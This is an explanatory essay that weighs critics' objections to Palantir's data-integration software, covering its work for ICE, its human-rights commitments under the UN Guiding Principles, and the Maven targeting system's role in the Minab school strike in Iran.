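# Critics' objections to Palantir and the military use of AI

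## What Palantir sells and what the dispute is about

Palantir Technologies is an American software company. Its products combine records that armies, police forces, government agencies and businesses keep in separate systems, so that staff can search and act on them in one place. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded it in 2003, and Karp is its chief executive. Thiel and his venture fund paid most of the initial cost of about $30 million. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm linked to the CIA, invested about $2 million and introduced the founders to intelligence analysts, whose demands shaped the software over the next two years.

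Palantir's revenue reached $4.48 billion in 2025. The company reported 954 customers at the end of that year in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Governments provided 54% of the revenue, and customers in the United States provided 74%. American government customers include the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Palantir is the main software integrator for the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which is AI-enabled targeting and command software. For ICE, it builds ImmigrationOS, a system to select, track and process people for deportation. Talking Rights (2025), a blog of the Institute for Human Rights at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, lists Britain, NATO, Israel, Ukraine, France, Denmark and several German states among the other users.

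The contracts differ greatly in size. MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025) reported a US Navy contract worth nearly $1 billion and an ICE contract worth $30 million. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, puts ICE's total awards between 2011 and June 2026 at $435 million. That is about a tenth of Palantir's revenue in 2025 alone, so ICE contributes little to the company's revenue despite its prominence in the dispute.

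### From separate files to one profile

Palantir has four main platforms. Gotham serves defence, intelligence and police users, and Foundry serves companies and civilian agencies. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects other firms' large language models to a customer's data and tools. Apollo installs and updates the other three.

In a white paper on privacy and governance, Palantir (2024) explains the method through Foundry, which often underlies Gotham too. Engineers first connect the customer's databases to that customer's own installation of the software. Administrators can mark sensitive data as they arrive, down to a single cell in a table, and the marking stays with the data through every later analysis. A layer that Palantir calls the Ontology then turns the databases' rows and columns into objects that represent things in the world, such as a person, a vehicle or a payment,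 together with the links between them and the actions that staff can take. Rows in two databases that concern the same person become parts of one object.

Permissions limit what each user can see by role, period or purpose. Administrators can require users to give a reason before a sensitive step such as an export, and the system logs the reason with the user's identity and the time. Within those limits, an analyst can search, rank the results and pass on a task from one screen. AIP lets a language model do some of this work, and the customer can add points where a person reviews it.

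A hypothetical case shows what joining databases adds. A man enters a country on a visa that expires on 1 March. The visa office has his name, his date of birth and the hotel where he first stayed. In May, a police camera outside a food warehouse records a licence plate number, the place and the time. The vehicle registry has a name, a date of birth, a plate number and a home address. The visa office does not know where the man lives, the police do not know whose car they photographed, and the registry holds no visa records. But the name and date of birth connect the visa file to the registry, and the plate number connects the registry to the camera record. Joining them produces one profile of a man whose visa has expired, with his home address and a place where his car has been.

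The profile uses only facts that were already on file. An officer could have compiled it by hand with three requests and some time, but would have needed a reason to start with this man. Once the three databases are linked for everyone in them, an officer can instead search for every person with an expired visa whose car passed a camera in this county last month, and list the most recent addresses first. That search was hardly worth the effort when the databases were separate.

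Joining records can also spread a mistake. Suppose the man applied for an extension on time, but his application is in a system that hasn't been connected. His profile would then wrongly show that he had overstayed. Joining more records might fix this, since fuller records can protect people as well as help find them. Palantir (2026), in a letter to the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), notes that its work for ICE brings in court orders that block a person's removal.

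### "Not a data company"

Palantir usually answers the charge of surveillance by saying that the data belong to someone else. Its human rights policy describes Palantir as a software company, "not a data company", and its customers as the legal owners of their data. Its privacy statement uses the term "data processor", which in European data-protection law means a firm that handles personal data on the instructions of a "controller", here the customer, who decides why and how the data are used. Palantir went further in its *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), addressed to a UN special rapporteur who had accused it of helping Israel to watch Palestinians. It denied conducting surveillance at all, and also denied selling software for the purpose of "unlawful surveillance", a denial that does not cover lawful surveillance.

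All of this could be true in the invented case. The visa office, the police and the registry keep their records, and Palantir has none to sell. But ownership concerns who may decide what happens to the data, while the man's trouble comes from the links between the records. Palantir's annual report openly credits the analytical power of its platforms to their ability to "construct a model of the real world from countless data points".

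Some critics overstate their case, which makes it easier for Palantir to reply. The American Friends Service Committee claims in *What is Palantir?* (2026) that the company "vacuums up" data from governments and corporations and combines it all into one gigantic dataset. Palantir denies building any such database, and its letter to EFF describes each customer's installation as legally, technically and operationally separate. EFF makes a narrower and better claim. It accepts that there may be no central database but objects that ICE can query many databases through a single interface, which for the agent using it can be "a distinction without a difference". Keeping customers separate also does not determine how much data enters any one customer's system, since departments can agree to share data with each other.

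### Who objects, and to what

Human-rights and civil-liberties organisations are the largest group of critics. Amnesty International put its concerns to the company in a letter, *Palantir's Links to the Monitoring of Activists and Immigration Enforcement* (2025). Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Feng and Stanley (2026) ask in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* how culpable the company is for violations in the deportation drive. Scholars of AI and business ethics are another group, and Common Dreams reported in *'One of The Scariest Things I Have Seen'* (2026) that several were alarmed by the manifesto Palantir published in April 2026. Arms-control and peace campaigners object chiefly to the company's military work. According to EFF, former employees are among those raising similar concerns about ICE. In September, European trade unions joined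 rights groups in asking governments to drop the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Not Just Another Tech Company'* (2026).

Critics raise five main objections. The surveillance objection is that combining records lets a state find, follow and sort people on a scale that was impossible when the records were separate. The opacity objection is that secret contracts and vague language keep the public from learning what the software does. In *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), EPIC lawyer Calli Schroeder complains of "intentionally vague" wording in ICE's records. The lethal autonomy objection is the fear that targeting software shifts the choice of whom to kill from people to machines, even where a person approves each strike. Critics use "accelerationism" for the view that democracies must build military AI as fast as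 possible because rivals will not pause, and they respond that promoting this view speeds up the arms race. The entanglement objection is the worry that the company and the state depend on each other so heavily for money, staff and influence that neither can hold the other to account.

"Lethal autonomy" is a loose name for the third of these worries. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Palantir's targeting work involves decision-support systems, which propose or rank options while a person decides, and the dispute is over how much the person still decides. Critics have also blamed Palantir for Gospel and Lavender, two systems that the Israeli army reportedly uses to choose targets in Gaza. The company denies any part in either and says both existed before its partnership with Israel's defence ministry (Palantir, 2025).

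### Palantir's two replies

One reply to critics, based on democratic accountability, is that elected governments set policy, courts and inspectors check it, and customers control their own data and decisions. On this view, Palantir supplies tools that make abuse easier to detect. In its letter to EFF, the company cites data-sharing agreements, an "indelible audit log" of what users do, and the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how US federal agencies handle personal records. It calls the law a "floor" for its own assessment of risk. It also says it would rather support "imperfect but still functioning democracies" than make its help depend on politics.

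This argument has considerable merit. A logged system records an officer looking up a former partner's address, whereas a search through a filing cabinet may leave no record. And few of Palantir's critics would want a contractor to veto lawful policies that they themselves support.

The logs help less when the agency itself has ordered the abuse. Palantir says in the annual report that they serve the customer's compliance and audit teams, and according to the white paper, the customer's administrators choose which actions require a reason. Palantir adds in the human rights policy that legal, ethical and privacy limits restrict how far it can monitor what customers do. So the people who read the logs mostly work for the agency suspected of abuse, and how well the logs protect against abuse depends on the courts, inspectors and legislators who can make the agency disclose them. EFF says that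 authoritarian regimes have a long history of keeping extensive logs of their abuses.

Palantir does not leave everything to its customers. It has a list of countries where it will not operate, and it says it regularly turns work down. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* reproduces a passage in which the company accepts that suppliers of technology for the use of force "bear a responsibility" to confront the ethical problems, and that this responsibility grows as the technology becomes more involved in consequential decisions. Accepting that responsibility is hard to reconcile with saying simply that the customer decides.

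The other reply is that Palantir's work helps defend the West. The company says it was founded to help Western democracies protect their citizens without giving up civil liberties. In a letter to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which invites companies to answer allegations against them, Palantir argues that a strong military defends the liberties Americans enjoy at home, and that helping it to fight and win wars is "a moral good". This reasoning is serious because rights depend on states that can protect them. If hostile powers acquire better military software while democracies hold back, the people who lose will include those whose rights the critics want to defend.

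However, the argument covers a particular contract only if the customer is using the software lawfully and to defend a free society. It has little bearing on a wrongful deportation. It also fits awkwardly with the accountability reply, because a supplier that arms one side for its good cause has made a judgement about policy, which it claims not to do when it leaves policy to the voters.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

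Palantir and its critics both appeal to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people against abuse by businesses, companies must respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. The Principles create no new obligations in international law, so a breach is not in itself an offence. But under Principle 11, a company's responsibility goes beyond complying with national law and does not depend on whether the state meets its own obligations, so a government's approval does not relieve its supplier of that responsibility.

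How much a company must do depends on its connection to the harm. If it causes the harm, it must stop. If it contributes to the harm, it must stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct, to reduce any remaining harm. If it did not contribute but the harm is directly linked to its product through a business relationship, it should still try to prevent or mitigate the harm. If it has no leverage and cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that doing so might cause. The definition of a business relationship explicitly includes state bodies.

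Suppose the agency in the invented case locks the man up unlawfully. If Palantir's engineers had designed the ranking to ignore pending applications, the company would struggle to deny that it contributed. If the screen showed his application and the officers ignored it, the harm looks more like one linked to the product. The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is disputed. According to a UN paper for technology companies, included in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, a company may be causing or contributing to harm when a third party does the damage with its product. So even if customers make the decisions, Palantir still has some duty, though what it has to do may change.

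A company must carry out human-rights due diligence by assessing actual and possible harms, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action worked and telling outsiders what it did. It must continue for as long as the business relationship lasts, because risks change. Good deeds elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect human rights, which weakens any argument that defending the West excuses such failures. States should also oversee the companies they hire for services that affect rights. In ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, UN experts apply the Principles to governments and businesses that buy and deploy AI.

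Palantir's policy endorses the Principles but states that its commitments do not extend to customers, given the company's "limited role" in their use of the software. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* argues that the policy directly contradicts the company's description of itself as a mere data processor. This slightly overstates the conflict, since being a processor is a status in data-protection law and does not settle the human-rights question. Still, the policy is in tension with itself, because it also promises that Palantir will respond to claims of misuse by exploring every means at its disposal, up to ending the contract.

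Confidentiality makes that promise hard to check. Palantir cites the Principles' protection for "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", which appears in Principle 21. The same principle requires companies to publish enough for outsiders to judge whether their response to a particular harm was adequate. Under the Principles, a company that stays with an abusive customer must also be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. EFF asked Palantir which reports of misuse it had received, what it had changed as a result and how quickly. Palantir described its internal framework but gave no example.

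## Immigration enforcement in the United States

Palantir has worked for ICE since 2011. For most of that time its customer was Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the branch that pursues cross-border crimes such as drug trafficking and people smuggling. Another branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), arrests, detains and deports people. Palantir long denied that its software supported ERO's work, but in April 2025 it took on a contract to support that work.

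### Case files, target lists and a phone app

The later systems grew out of Investigative Case Management (ICM). The Obama administration awarded Palantir $41 million in 2014 to build and maintain it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025). In ICM, an agent opens an electronic file for an investigation and attaches records to it. One record can belong to several investigations, so a phone number from a smuggling case can lead the agent to a fraud case where it also appears.

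ICM also draws on government and commercial databases. The American Friends Service Committee, or AFSC (2026), lists immigration and employment history, biometrics, location data, financial activity and licence plates, along with social media profiles and family relationships that data brokers have collected. The ACLU cites training documents, which the Guardian reported on, that taught agents to upload files to ICM from phones they had seized at the border or during an arrest. US citizens are in the system too, because they can face criminal prosecution.

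Palantir also supplied FALCON, a pair of search tools. Staff used one to search ICE's existing data and show connections within it, and the other to check tips against databases and build profiles from them.

On 11 April 2025, ICE ordered ImmigrationOS for $30 million by modifying its ICM contract. Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), a collection of the organisation's correspondence with the company, reproduces ICE's requirements. The system had to help ERO select and apprehend people according to ICE's priorities, and manage each case from identification to removal, including the logistics of deportation. It also had to show, in near real time, who had left the country voluntarily, so that officers would stop looking for them. ICE named three priority groups: affiliates of international criminal organisations, violent criminals and people who had overstayed their visas. The man in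 the earlier example would belong to the last group, although overstaying a visa is normally a civil violation, not a crime.

Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone* describes ImmigrationOS as an extension of ICE's Investigative Case Management system. Records that Homeland Security Investigations gathered to investigate crime therefore share a platform with the tools that Enforcement and Removal Operations uses to deport people.

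Officers in the field have an app called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), which Palantir describes as part of the same pilot project. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the app compiles dossiers on targets, puts them into lists, maps their locations and gives a "confidence score" for the accuracy of the information on each target. Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE comes standard on the phone issued to every deportation officer.

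ICE introduced the app while it was hiring more than 12,000 people. One new officer told Loftus that recruits could open it before they had passed a full background check. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, said that ELITE had not gone through the usual privacy process. Loftus found that the government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires. These failures are more the government's than Palantir's, but they weaken Palantir's defence. Access controls protect little if the agency gives access to people it hasn't fully vetted, and Palantir can hardly rely on government oversight when the government has skipped part of it.

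### The contracts by late 2026

The pilot soon became a regular service. *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) reported that ICE awarded Palantir another $29.9 million in September 2025 to renew licences and maintain ImmigrationOS. ICE did not hold a competition, saying that only Palantir could do the work.

Fortune (2025) reported that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for citizenship and work permits, also began paying Palantir at the end of October 2025 for the first phase of a system to vet "wedding-based schemes". Three months earlier, Palantir had told Amnesty that it had never had a contract with USCIS. In February 2026, DHS signed a purchase agreement that allows it to place up to $1 billion in future orders with Palantir.

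In June 2026, ICE paid about $45.8 million to modernise ICM. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found procurement records showing that by August ICE was planning to buy more data from the data broker LexisNexis, partly for ERO's use, and could feed it into a Palantir platform. In October, ICE cancelled a competition to manage visa-screening records and chose to move them onto Palantir's Foundry. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, notes that ICE gave no price, schedule or evaluation to explain why it had picked Palantir. In 2022, an inspector general had found that 13 of 120 sampled visa files lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions. The inspector general's recommendations were still open in October 2026, and ICE did not explain how it would check the records it moved.

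The total value of ICE's awards to Palantir is uncertain. AFSC's profile of the company put the awards at $435 million, while AFSC's factsheet from the same month gave a combined value of more than $287 million for roughly the same years. It is clearer that Palantir's immigration work expanded, from one ICE branch at the start of 2025 to both branches and USCIS by late 2026.

There is a practical case for this growth. HSI spent more than $150 million on its own analytics platform, RAVEn, but according to Tang, an inspector general found that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. Buying software that works is a reasonable response. But it can lead to vendor lock-in, because each system that ICE moves to Palantir makes the next move cheaper and leaving more expensive.

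### Amnesty's two investigations

Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) found a high risk that Palantir was contributing to serious abuses of migrants and asylum seekers through ICM and FALCON. It relied on two operations, both of which separated families. In 2017, HSI and ERO arrested more than 400 people in an operation against parents and carers of children who had arrived alone. Amnesty cites ICE's operational plan as evidence about these arrests. In August 2019, ICE arrested nearly 700 people at workplaces in Mississippi. Amnesty's evidence about this operation includes a search-warrant application and a DHS privacy assessment.

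Palantir replied that it had contracts only with HSI and that its software did not facilitate ERO's civil enforcement. Amnesty International cited a 2016 privacy assessment in which DHS wrote that "ERO also uses ICM data to inform its civil cases". Palantir disputed the assessment's accuracy. Amnesty has the better evidence on this point, because DHS was describing how it used its own system, and Palantir says it has limited ability to monitor customers.

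Amnesty International's finding on due diligence is more of an inference. It had asked Palantir what risks the company had identified in these contracts and what it had done about them. Palantir described a team of privacy specialists who train its engineers to flag concerns, but gave no details of risks, measures or results. Amnesty concluded that the company appeared to have no adequate process. Palantir may have done more than it disclosed, but it had not shown what the UN Guiding Principles expect a company to show. Amnesty asked it to consider suspending products that facilitated civil immigration enforcement until it could do so.

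In its 2020 reply, Palantir wrote that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO and with Customs and Border Protection (CBP) under the Trump administration because it shared Amnesty's concern about serious violations and disproportionate enforcement. But five years later, with Trump president again, it accepted work for ERO.

In July 2025, Amnesty International raised a new concern about "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that monitors social media and visa records to find foreigners whose visas the government might revoke. The people at risk included students who had protested in support of Palestinians. In its letter, Amnesty wrote that ImmigrationOS could monitor social media automatically, and that this matched the capabilities of Catch and Revoke. Amnesty relied on procurement records from 2014 and 2025, a government list of AI projects, and press reports of leaked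 messages in which Palantir's Akash Jain described building new "data integrations and workflows" with ICE.

Palantir answered that it did not provide the programme's operating system, that the State Department led the effort, and that its ICE pilot was unrelated. It also denied that its ICE work enabled the monitoring of student activists. In its reply of 8 August, Amnesty International said it had never claimed that Palantir ran the programme's platform, and it removed its references to open-source monitoring capabilities in ImmigrationOS. This was a substantial concession, because the supposed match in capabilities had been the most direct link between ImmigrationOS and the students.

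After the State Department revokes a visa, ICE has to find and detain the person. Amnesty International argues that this implicates Palantir's products, because the company supplies both HSI and ERO. HSI agents testified in court about arrests of foreign students and academics, including that of Rümeysa Öztürk, a student at Tufts University. One supervisor said he could not recall a visa revocation coming "top-down like this" and that he had asked a lawyer whether the arrest was legal.

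None of these documents shows an officer using Palantir's software to choose, find or arrest a particular student. The testimony shows HSI's role, and the procurement records show what HSI and ERO bought. Agents detained Öztürk in March 2025, before ICE had ordered ImmigrationOS, so they could not have used it. They could have used ICM, which HSI already had, but even a file on her in ICM would not prove that the software led them to her.

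Amnesty's argument about what Palantir knew is stronger. Palantir recognised the danger in 2020 and then accepted work closer to it, so it should be able to explain what changed. Amnesty asked for Palantir's risk assessments and any contract terms that kept ICE from using the software for Catch and Revoke. It also asked Palantir to support its claim that staying involved leads to better outcomes than leaving.

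### The exchange with EFF

In 2026 EFF asked Palantir to apply its own human-rights promises to its work with ICE. EFF wanted to know what due diligence the company had done before first contracting with ICE and DHS, how it had reviewed the work since, and whether it had used every available means to prevent harm. Palantir (2026) replied on 6 March. The table lists the main points.

| Issue | Palantir's answer | What EFF made of it |
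|---|---|---|
| Work for CBP | It has no contract with CBP but might accept one | Accepted the correction |
| A database of protesters | It is not involved and knows of no such effort | Asked what stops ICE from using existing tools against observers |
| The purpose of ELITE | To find likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges | Cited testimony and a leaked guide that suggest wider use |
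| Health data | Any sharing with ICE is limited and subject to the Privacy Act and other laws | Objected that Palantir named no specific legal basis |
| Due diligence on ICE | It assesses risk when it takes on customers and designs uses | Found no account of who reviews the ICE work, how often or with what result |

The sharpest factual dispute is over ELITE. Palantir denies that the tool's purpose is to find places where many people could be detained. EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used it to decide where to conduct sweeps, drawing on information that included data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also cites a leaked user guide for "Special Operations", with instructions for operators to turn off filters and display every target in a dataset.

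Both accounts could be partly true. Software that maps individual addresses also shows where they cluster, and an officer can use the clusters to pick a neighbourhood. But the leaked guide, if genuine, counts against Palantir's narrow description because it shows that ICE had a documented procedure for the wider view, though not how often officers followed it.

EFF adds that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with no criminal history or removal order. This is strong evidence about ICE's conduct but weaker evidence about the software, since officers can stop people in the street without an app. Connecting the two would require comparing the places ELITE highlighted with the arrests that followed.

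A later lawsuit bears on Palantir's denial about protesters. In February 2026, people who had watched and filmed ICE operations in Maine sued DHS. OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had said that no database was "tracking United States citizens". In a filing that became public in October, the plaintiffs alleged that an agent had created ICM profiles of six observers. The agent allegedly labelled two people "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor", and warned a plaintiff that people who did such things might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that the government counts eight profiles.

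DHS calls the claim "meritless". In its motion to dismiss, the government argued that these were isolated incidents that DHS policy prohibits, and that they did not amount to unconstitutional retaliation. The existence of the profiles therefore seems well supported, but the motive and legality are for the court to decide.

Palantir's denial can still be literally correct, because an agent can enter protesters into an existing case system without anyone building a protester database. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that the same court records show ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's border screening. So records can reach CBP even though CBP is not Palantir's customer.

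EFF concluded that if Palantir reads its own commitments in good faith, it should end the ICE contract and refuse or end work with any other agency that predictably violates those commitments. EFF argues that human rights are a matter of outcomes, so audit logs and review frameworks count only if they change something when evidence of abuse appears. This is persuasive as a criticism of Palantir's letter, but the case for leaving omits a step that the UN Guiding Principles require. EFF does not weigh the harm that withdrawal itself might cause, for instance if officers missed court orders that protect some people from removal.

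### Employees and investors

Palantir employees petitioned against the company's ICE contracts in 2019, but Karp refused to change course. In May 2025, 13 former employees signed an open letter condemning Palantir's work with the Trump administration. They accused the company's leaders of abandoning its founding ideals and violating its code of conduct. Linda Xia, a signatory who was an engineer at Palantir until 2024, told the New York Times that the problem was how the administration intended to use the technology, not the technology itself.

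Thirteen signatures are very few for a company that had about 3,900 employees at the end of 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because the signatories had already left and current staff risk more by speaking. The letter doesn't show that most of the workforce objects, but it is valuable because the signatories knew the company's promises from the inside.

In April 2026 WIRED reported unease among current as well as former Palantir staff. Some had begun to wonder whether they were "the bad guys", according to Futurism's account of the report, and one described "a bit of an identity crisis". A month earlier, in its letter to EFF, Palantir had promised to keep supporting people who help institutions function "even when that work is controversial".

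Investors have applied some pressure. In February 2026, the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked the board's independent members to commission an outside review of the DHS and ICE work. Other investors seemed unconcerned, and the shares closed at a then-record $208.88 that October.

### What an election can settle

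Palantir defends its ICE work by appealing to democratic accountability. It told Amnesty that a contractor should not set policy for the United States and is not "an oversight authority". Amnesty agrees that setting policy is not Palantir's job. Palantir also told EFF that talks on the ICE pilot had begun under President Biden, which supports its claim that it serves institutions rather than parties.

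That leaves open whether Palantir contributes to unlawful acts. Suppose ELITE shows twelve people with final removal orders in one apartment block. Officers go there, arrest the twelve, and also hold a neighbour for three days after he has shown them proof that he is a lawful resident. Even if voters chose the policy that led to the twelve arrests, that would not make the neighbour's detention lawful. Whether Palantir contributed to it would depend on whether the software encouraged sweeps of whole buildings, whether the company knew that such sweeps led to wrongful detentions, and whether it could have changed the design.

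Declining a contract is also different from overruling a government. When Palantir refused to work for ERO during Trump's first term, the government still set immigration policy and ERO still deported people. Palantir now says its support should not depend on political orientation, but its 2020 refusal was expressly about "the current Administration", so it has already made the kind of judgement it now says a contractor should leave to others.

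The defence also relies on others to check the government. Yet in April 2026, months after officers got ELITE on their phones, members of Congress were still demanding answers about Palantir's tools in a letter to DHS and ICE (Office of Representative Goldman, 2026).

Palantir may be right that leaving would make matters worse, since ICE might turn to cruder tools that keep poorer records. But if ICE would struggle without Palantir, Palantir has leverage. ICE has justified awards to Palantir by saying that no other company could do the work, and HSI's own platform failed. Palantir could therefore insist on a published privacy assessment before it switches on a new tool, or on limits to searches by area. In its 2025 letter to Amnesty and its 2026 letter to EFF, Palantir gives no example of a condition it has set for ICE.

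## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The US military was using the Maven Smart System to help choose its targets, and critics blamed the strike on overreliance on AI. Later evidence suggests the cause was an old database error that neither the software nor its users detected in time.

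### From sensor data to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Maven Smart System is the platform that analysts and commanders use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how a target moves through the system.

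Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. These can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and written documents. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles, and the system draws a yellow box on the screen around each possible target. Analysts then check the labels. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's fell below 30% in bad weather. The models may well have improved since.

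Once a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could attack it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen, and later checks the damage there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. People therefore make decisions when they check a label, approve a target, choose a weapon and order the attack. The map also marks schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones, but this protects a school only if the military's records list it as a school.

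Through Palantir's AIP, staff can use large language models to question all this material in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of, say, missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies Maven's computer-vision models, said that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure measures whether the targets were correct. The language model was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war, but the Pentagon has since replaced it, according to Palantir's chief technology officer in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says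 the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

### Where decision support ends

Used in this way, Maven is a decision-support system, because a person has to act before any weapon is fired, but how much that person must do can vary. In May 2026 Palantir representatives described to the defence publisher Janes a chain in which a human operator approves a target and the software connects everything else, from the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that in trials a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet. In another example, the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

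Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, told Janes that a human remains "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. She added that the system could adapt to how far a military wanted to automate targeting, within legal bounds. Final human approval therefore depends mainly on the customer's choices and the law. That approval may also mean little in practice, since a pilot who confirms a target on arrival may know almost nothing about why it is on the list.

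International talks deal mostly with weapons that operate without that approval. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block a ban. The expert group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding agreement by that year. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Even if states agreed on one, it might not cover Maven, because the group's draft text concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ordinary laws of war apply to both Maven and autonomous weapons.

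### One target every 86 seconds

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed.

Each target may have received more than 86 seconds of human attention, because several teams can review targets at the same time and can start days or years before the first strike. Suppose that 20 teams worked around the clock on the first day, each handling one target at a time. They would have 480 hours to divide among 1,000 targets, or about 29 minutes each. If they had started a week earlier, they would have almost four hours for each target. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual time per target.

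The pace matters more for the number of mistakes. If one target in 1,000 were wrong, the military would hit about one wrong target on the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, so the same error rate would mean about 13 wrong ones. At a slower pace with the same error rate, the military would make fewer mistakes over the same period and have more time to learn from each.

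The reduction in staff is just as large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Exercises are better for measuring speed than for testing whether years-old intelligence about a real town is still correct.

Still, there is a good argument that the software could give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, analysts would have five hours. The military could use that time to check each target more carefully or to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official,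 told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, it appears to have had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

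An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this account to the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

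Two cruise missiles hit the school at around 10:45 a.m. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and a March article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

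President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In March, however, the New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that officers at Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supported that explanation, citing former military leaders who said the IRGC complex would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners choose in advance, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that, contrary to early accounts, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part.

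In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, and according to Erfan's summary, staff cuts had reduced their team at Central Command from ten people to one.

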